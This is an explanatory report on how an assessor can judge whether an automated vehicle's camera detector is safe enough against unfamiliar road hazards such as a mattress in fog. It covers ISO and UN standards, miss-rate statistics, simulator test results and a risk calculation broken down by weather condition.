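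An assessor can test the detector, monitor and response together by counting silent misses, which are hazards the detector misses while no alarm is active. For example, if a detector misses 110 of 200 hazards in fog and an alarm is active during 88 of those misses, the other 22 are silent. The developer should report this number with the share of driving time spent under alarm in each kind of weather. If the alarm is always on in fog, no misses there count as silent. The assessor then has to check whether the vehicle drives slowly enough in fog to stop for hazards it detects late, and what protects it from hazards the camera never detects.

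## Judging safety for objects outside the training classes

A detector that misses 60% of hazards outside its training classes in fog may be safe enough in a shuttle that drives at 15 km/h, while one that misses 5% may be too dangerous on a motorway. An assessor has to combine the miss rate with how often the vehicle meets such hazards, what it does after a miss, and how much risk is acceptable. Two ISO documents describe how to make this assessment, but neither sets a threshold for passing.

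### What the ISO documents require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers faults such as a broken camera or a software bug. A detector can miss a mattress without having any such fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers dangers from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The causes it lists include failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and poor robustness to environmental conditions.

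The standard describes the steps by which such a danger develops, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies them to neural networks. A triggering condition, such as a mattress in fog, exposes a functional insufficiency, such as a detector that never learned to report mattresses. The result is an output insufficiency (no box), which may lead to hazardous behaviour (the vehicle drives on). The last step does not follow in one of the paper's examples, where a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for another, but both require the vehicle to stop, so it behaves correctly.

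ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For unknown scenarios, clause 11 requires the developer to validate that the remaining risk is acceptable, as Abrecht and colleagues explain, and clause 13 requires monitoring of vehicles in use to check the estimate of that risk and find new risks. An object outside the detector's training classes can still be part of a known scenario. A mattress in fog, for example, is a known scenario once someone has written it down and tested it. A developer who has tested 50 kinds of object outside the training classes has covered 50 known scenarios and still has to address the unknown ones.

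ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 to machine-learned components. It covers safety requirements, training and test data, testing, and measures during operation. It gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. For each project, the developer must instead build an assurance argument that links every safety claim to evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards, so a detector's conformity to it does not show that the vehicle's risk is acceptable.

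Both documents are current as of October 2026, but ISO marks them as due for revision. A working draft of a second edition of ISO 21448 reached the study stage on 3 July 2026. On 7 October, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* as the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series. A safety case should therefore name the edition it follows.

Developers sometimes skip this analysis for parts with a low rating under ISO 26262, which rates a hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs, and how well a driver could control it. The lowest rating, "quality management" or QM, brings no special safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, in which even a life-threatening hazard gets QM if it is very rare and drivers can normally control it. An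 object on the road in fog could easily fit that description in a car with a human driver. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that QM parts can still cause SOTIF hazards, so an assessor should not accept the rating as a reason to leave the detector out of the analysis.

### UN and US rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to the site's *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, test in simulation and on both tracks and real roads, document a safety case, and monitor vehicles after deployment. A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone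 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft does not rest on a single performance figure. The assessor therefore still has to decide what recall is good enough for objects such as mattresses.

The United Nations (2026) still called Regulation No. 185 a draft in a notice dated 30 July. Countries in the underlying treaty can decline to apply a regulation, and they normally have six months to object to it, so this one is unlikely to take effect before the end of January 2027.

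The United States is not a party to that treaty. It is a party to the treaty under which the technical regulation was made, but a technical regulation has no force there until the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, writes its own rule. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a model before sale. An assessor of a US vehicle should check the NHTSA rules and exemptions in force on the day of the assessment, because the UN texts do not replace them.

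### The assessment in six steps

1. Write down the detector's class list and the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).
2. List the hazards outside the class list that the vehicle could meet there.
3. Estimate how often it meets each one in each condition.
4. Measure how often the detector misses them at the threshold the vehicle will use.
5. Find out what the vehicle does after a miss.
6. Compare the remaining risk with a limit set in advance.

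The class list should come with the labelling instructions, since they determine whether a child on a scooter counts as familiar. The ODD's limits should be quantities that the vehicle can measure, such as 150 metres of visibility. Abrecht and colleagues point out that an ODD can specify the lanes, signs and weather at a junction, but not every colour, texture and combination of objects. The world also changes. Many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, for example, so a detector trained on them would generally classify the riders as pedestrians.

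For the list of hazards, the assessor can use road authorities' records of debris, counts of animals killed on roads, insurance claims, the developer's own driving logs, and the class lists of test sets such as OpenAD. No list will be complete, but the assessor can estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, says that the share of future encounters with types not yet seen is roughly:

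types seen exactly once ÷ all encounters so far

Suppose the logs contain 400 encounters with 60 types of object, and 24 of those types appear only once. Then about 24/400 = 6% of future encounters will be with a type not in the logs. This estimate depends on how finely the assessor divides objects into types. If "sofa" and "mattress" are combined into "furniture", fewer types appear only once and the estimate falls. The estimate also holds only for roads and weather like those in the logs.

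### How often the vehicle meets each hazard

Counting encounters from the detector's own output gives too low a rate, because it leaves out every object the detector missed. The count has to come from another source, such as lidar or people who review a random sample of the video.

Two independent counts can also be used to estimate how many objects both missed. If reviewers find 60 objects and lidar finds 80, with 48 in both counts, the reviewers found 60% of the lidar's objects. If they found the same share of all objects, the true total is 60 ÷ 0.60 = 100, and both counts missed 8. In fog, the reviewers and the lidar tend to miss the same distant objects, so the true total is probably higher than this estimate.

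The rate also has to be estimated separately for each condition. Wind brings down branches and loosens loads, so a rate from calm, clear days may be too low for storms.

### What a test without misses proves

Suppose a detector finds the hazard in all 300 independent encounters. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

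(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

A perfect result in 300 encounters therefore still allows a miss rate of about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of encounters. The bound rises quickly once there are misses:

| Independent encounters | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 5 | 3.5% |
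| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Frames of the same obstacle are not independent, so 300 results from ten obstacles, with 30 frames of each, are best treated as ten encounters. This raises the bound from 1% to 26%.

The tester also has to define a missed encounter, since a detector may miss a tyre at 90 metres and find it at 40. One workable definition is that the detector never reports the object in three consecutive frames before the vehicle reaches its stopping distance from the object, so a box that first appears one frame before impact counts as a miss.

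The bound applies only to hazards like those in the test. Three hundred encounters with one mattress in different places show little about how well the detector finds ladders. The bound also fails if the developer retrains the detector after a bad result and repeats the test on the same objects, because the detector may have improved only on those objects. Each new test needs hazards that the developer has not seen.

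Ordinary driving rarely includes enough encounters with unlisted hazards for a test. If a vehicle meets two per 100,000 km in fog, it has to drive 15 million km in fog to meet 300, or 750 million km in total if 2% of its driving is in fog. Testers therefore have to place hazards on a track or in a fog chamber and use the four-cell test to compare clear and degraded images.

### From a missed box to a collision

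How much a missed object affects safety depends on what the vehicle does next, so the assessor needs closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what happens. The best-known recent example is *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which tested seven research models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its simulated elephants were in the news in April 2026. *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants* (Prada, 2026) mistakenly presented the work as a finding about today's self-driving cars.

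They built 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a changed version. For example, an animal might replace a pedestrian, or an obstacle the model has never seen might replace a familiar one. The changes affect objects, layouts and behaviour, but not weather.

The success rate fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. The table shows a rule-based driver and the four models that drove well on the standard routes. The last column covers routes with obstacles unlike CARLA's own and combines the success rate with a driving score on a scale from 0 to 100.

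| Driving model | What it receives | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Score, unseen obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 11.4 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 11.9 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.8 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 11.7 |
| PDMLite-F2D | Simulator data, with hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | Not reported |

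PlanT received the true position of every object, yet did about as badly with unseen obstacles as the camera models. In one construction scene, its score fell from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. A detector that found every obstacle would not have helped this planner. The rule-based driver did well, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so its score mainly shows that the routes are drivable.

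Vehicles sometimes behaved safely even when the label was wrong. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to behave correctly around animals with long, upright legs, such as deer and zebras. HiP-AD sometimes put a "pedestrian" box on the legs, and the vehicle slowed down. The models often mislabeled pigs and crocodiles or did not react to them.

These failures occurred in a simulator, with models that learned much of their behaviour there, so the percentages do not carry over to commercial vehicles. Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for real roads. The results are still good evidence that measuring a detector's recall cannot replace testing the whole vehicle.

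Crash reports and recall notices describe real collisions but often omit the cause. If a vehicle hit a chain across a road, for example, the detector may have missed the chain, its box may have scored below the threshold, or the planner may have ignored a correct box. An assessor should count a collision as a perception failure only if the filing or the logs show that it was one. For every collision or near miss with an object outside the training classes, the developer should supply the boxes before and after thresholding, the data from other sensors, the planned path and the speed.

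### A risk sum by weather condition

With these quantities, the assessor can estimate the number of collisions. For each hazard and condition:

collisions = distance driven × encounters per km × share missed × share of misses that end in a collision

The table shows this calculation for one million kilometres. All the input figures are invented, and the miss rates are per encounter. The collision share is lowest on clear days because another sensor or a late detection is more likely to prevent a crash.

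| Condition | Distance (km) | Encounters per 100,000 km | Encounters | Missed | Misses that end in a collision | Collisions | Collisions per million km in this condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 700,000 | 2 | 14.0 | 10% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Clear night | 200,000 | 2 | 4.0 | 30% | 30% | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Rain | 80,000 | 3 | 2.4 | 25% | 30% | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| Fog | 20,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 0.12 | 6.0 |
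| All | 1,000,000 | – | 20.8 | – | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The vehicle has 15 times as many collisions per kilometre in fog as on a clear day, but fog accounts for only 13% of all collisions because the vehicle rarely drives in it. Night accounts for the most. If the limit were one collision per million kilometres, the vehicle would pass overall while failing at night, in rain and in fog. An assessor should set a limit for each condition as well as an overall limit. Otherwise, a developer could lower the average by driving more on clear days.

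The accuracy of the sum depends on both the miss rates and the hazard counts. Suppose the 60% miss rate in fog comes from 18 misses in 30 encounters. Its upper bound is about 75%, which would raise the total only from 0.94 to 0.97. But if the vehicle meets ten hazards per 100,000 km in fog instead of two, the total rises to 1.42. The hazard count matters more in this example, although developers usually put far more work into measuring the detector than into counting hazards.

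The table also covers only hazards on the list. If 6% of encounters are with unlisted types, as in the earlier example, the vehicle has about 1.3 more encounters per million kilometres. No test has measured how often the detector misses these objects. If the assessor assumes that it misses all of them and that 30% of the misses end in a collision, the total rises by 0.4 collisions per million kilometres and exceeds the limit. This assumption is cautious, but it produces an estimate for unknown scenarios that the developer can challenge with evidence.

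Hitting a cardboard box is less likely to injure someone than hitting a cow or a person lying in the road. The full calculation should therefore have a row for each type of hazard in each condition, with each row multiplied by the chance that the collision injures someone. It should also include harm from false alarms.

### Whether objects near the planned path should count more

Many safety engineers want test scores to give more weight to objects that matter for driving safely. Missing a mattress is more likely to cause a crash if it is in the lane than if it is on the far pavement. Abrecht and colleagues make a similar point about training, where standard methods count every example equally although some errors are far more dangerous than others. One remedy they describe is to weight the examples by severity.

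The choice of weights can change recall enough that a developer who sets them after seeing the results can make a failing detector pass. Suppose 40 hazards lie in the planned path and 60 beside it, and the detector finds 36 of the first group and 24 of the second. Its unweighted recall is 60%. If hazards beside the path count one tenth as much, recall is (36 + 2.4) ÷ (40 + 6) = 83%. If they count half as much, it is 69%.

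A more basic objection is that the planned path comes from the system under test. If the planner misreads the road and plans the wrong path, objects on that path get high weights and objects on the correct path get low weights. An object beside the planned path can also end up in the vehicle's way, for example if the vehicle swerves to avoid a cyclist or a dog on the verge runs into the road.

Ignoring objects beside the path would also hide overreactions to them. In *Fail2Drive*, PlanT swerved widely around a mailbox that stood on the centre line but did not block its way, and the swerve could have caused a collision with other traffic.

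Weighting by relevance is sound if the assessor bases the weights on the road layout instead of the vehicle's plan. The marked area from the section on clear images works for this, as long as it covers everywhere the vehicle could go within its stopping distance. The assessor should fix this area and the weights before the test and report both weighted and unweighted recall.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

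ISO 21448 leaves the limit, or acceptance criterion, to the developer. An ISO (2021) draft of the standard, now superseded, gave a maximum number of incidents per hour as one example and an accident rate derived from traffic statistics as another. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for choosing a limit:

- The system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces (known by its French initials, GAMAB).
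- Its benefits must outweigh any new risks (positive risk balance).
- The developer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- The system must not add noticeably to the lowest natural death rate of any age group (minimal endogenous mortality, or MEM).

Positive risk balance and ALARP can give different answers. An automated vehicle never drives drunk, so it could have fewer crashes than human drivers overall while hitting more unlisted objects, such as mattresses, in fog. It might satisfy positive risk balance, but under ALARP the developer would also have to show that slowing down in fog, or adding a sensor, was not reasonably practicable. ALARP is the better test for unlisted objects because the developer cannot use safety gains elsewhere to justify a hazard it could reasonably reduce.

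Comparisons with human drivers also need matching conditions. People hit debris at a higher rate in fog than on clear days, so an autonomous vehicle's collision rate in fog should be compared with the human rate in similar fog on similar roads, not with an average over all weather.

After choosing an overall limit, the developer divides it into targets for each class of scenario and runs enough tests to support each one. If the target for fog is a miss rate of at most 1%, the developer needs at least 300 independent encounters in fog without a miss, and more if there are any misses.

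### Three ways to argue that the vehicle is safe

**Restricting where the vehicle drives.** ISO 21448 includes functional restrictions among its measures for reducing risk. They work best when the operator controls the site. A shuttle on a fenced route that staff inspect every morning meets few unexpected objects, and at 15 km/h it can stop within about 6 metres. Restrictions also reduce risk without any improvement in detecting unfamiliar objects.

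The main objection is that an operational design domain (ODD) can exclude fog but not unfamiliar objects, such as a mattress on the road. In the hypothetical risk calculation, banning fog lowers the rate only from 0.94 to 0.84 collisions per million kilometres, because most of the collisions happen in other conditions. The vehicle also has to recognise when it has reached the limit of its ODD, and the camera monitors in the previous section often missed light fog. Abbaspour and colleagues give a similar example, in which a perception system wrongly judges the road suitable and lets the driver take their hands off the wheel. They recommend cross-checks between different sensors and conservative rules for switching on the hands-off feature.

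For a vehicle with lidar, relying on other sensors is the strongest safety argument on clear nights, because lidar still works well when the camera performs poorly.

Multiplying two sensors' miss rates can understate their combined miss rate because sensors can fail together. Suppose the camera system and the lidar each find every hazard in 100 encounters, which puts both miss rates below about 3%. Multiplying the two bounds suggests that the combined system misses fewer than 0.09% of hazards. Showing this directly would take about 3,300 encounters without a miss, so the 0.09% figure depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If thick spray blinds both sensors in 2% of encounters, the combined miss rate is at least 2%.

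The driving software may also fail to use what the lidar detects. TransFuser++ drove into obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data, without putting a box around them. It still scored about twice as high as the camera-only models on unseen obstacles, so the lidar probably helped, though the models also differ in other ways. A separate check for raised objects, with its own connection to the brakes, partly avoids this problem because it does not need to recognise the obstacle. The developer has to test the whole route from the laser to the brakes in each kind of weather.

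**Showing that the detector reports unlisted objects.** This argument addresses the weakness directly, and it is the only one available to a vehicle that drives on open roads with only cameras. Training on images with painted-in objects can teach a detector to draw boxes around many real obstacles it would otherwise miss.

But the retrained detector still missed some obstacles and produced many false boxes. Testing cannot cover every object that might fall onto a road, and researchers know almost nothing about how these detectors perform in degraded images. PlanT's failures also show that a planner may not respond sensibly to an object even when that object is in its input.

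None of the three arguments alone shows that a vehicle can safely drive fast on public roads in fog. In the most convincing safety case, the vehicle drives no faster than its sensors can support, the developer tests the camera and lidar together on the same hazards, and the detector's "unknown" boxes serve as additional warnings. A camera-only vehicle has no independent check on its camera, so its developer should have to show much better recall or accept much lower speeds.

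### After approval

The estimates need checking against real driving. If the risk sum predicts 0.94 collisions per million kilometres and the fleet has four in its first million, the chance of seeing at least four would be less than 2% if the prediction were correct. The developer should then restrict the vehicle while it investigates. It should also count encounters and near misses and compare them with the predictions for each condition, so that it doesn't have to wait for collisions to find errors in the estimates.

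ISO/PAS 8800 provides for regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and for new validation and approval after retraining. The assessor should agree beforehand which changes require the full set of tests, including changes to thresholds, text prompts and cameras.

### Evidence without which an assessor should refuse approval

- **Scope:** the detector's class list, its labelling instructions, and an ODD whose weather and light limits the vehicle can measure while driving.
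- **Hazards:** a list of unlisted hazards with its sources, and an estimate of how many encounters will involve something not on it.
- **Exposure:** encounter rates for each condition from a count that does not depend on the detector.
- **Misses:** results for unlisted hazards in clear and degraded conditions at the deployed threshold, by distance, with objects that got no box included.
- **Statistics:** the number of independent encounters behind each miss rate, and its upper bound.
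- **False alarms:** their rate in every permitted condition, and how the vehicle responds to them.
- **Vehicle behaviour:** closed-loop or track tests that include missed, mislabelled and "unknown" objects.
- **Other sensors:** results for the combined system on the same hazards, if the safety case depends on more than the camera.
- **ODD limits:** tests showing that the vehicle notices when it reaches a limit and can slow down or stop safely.
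- **Remaining risk:** a limit chosen before the tests, and a risk sum for each condition that includes hazards not on the list.
- **Monitoring:** a plan for recording encounters and near misses, with the results that would make the developer restrict or withdraw the vehicle.
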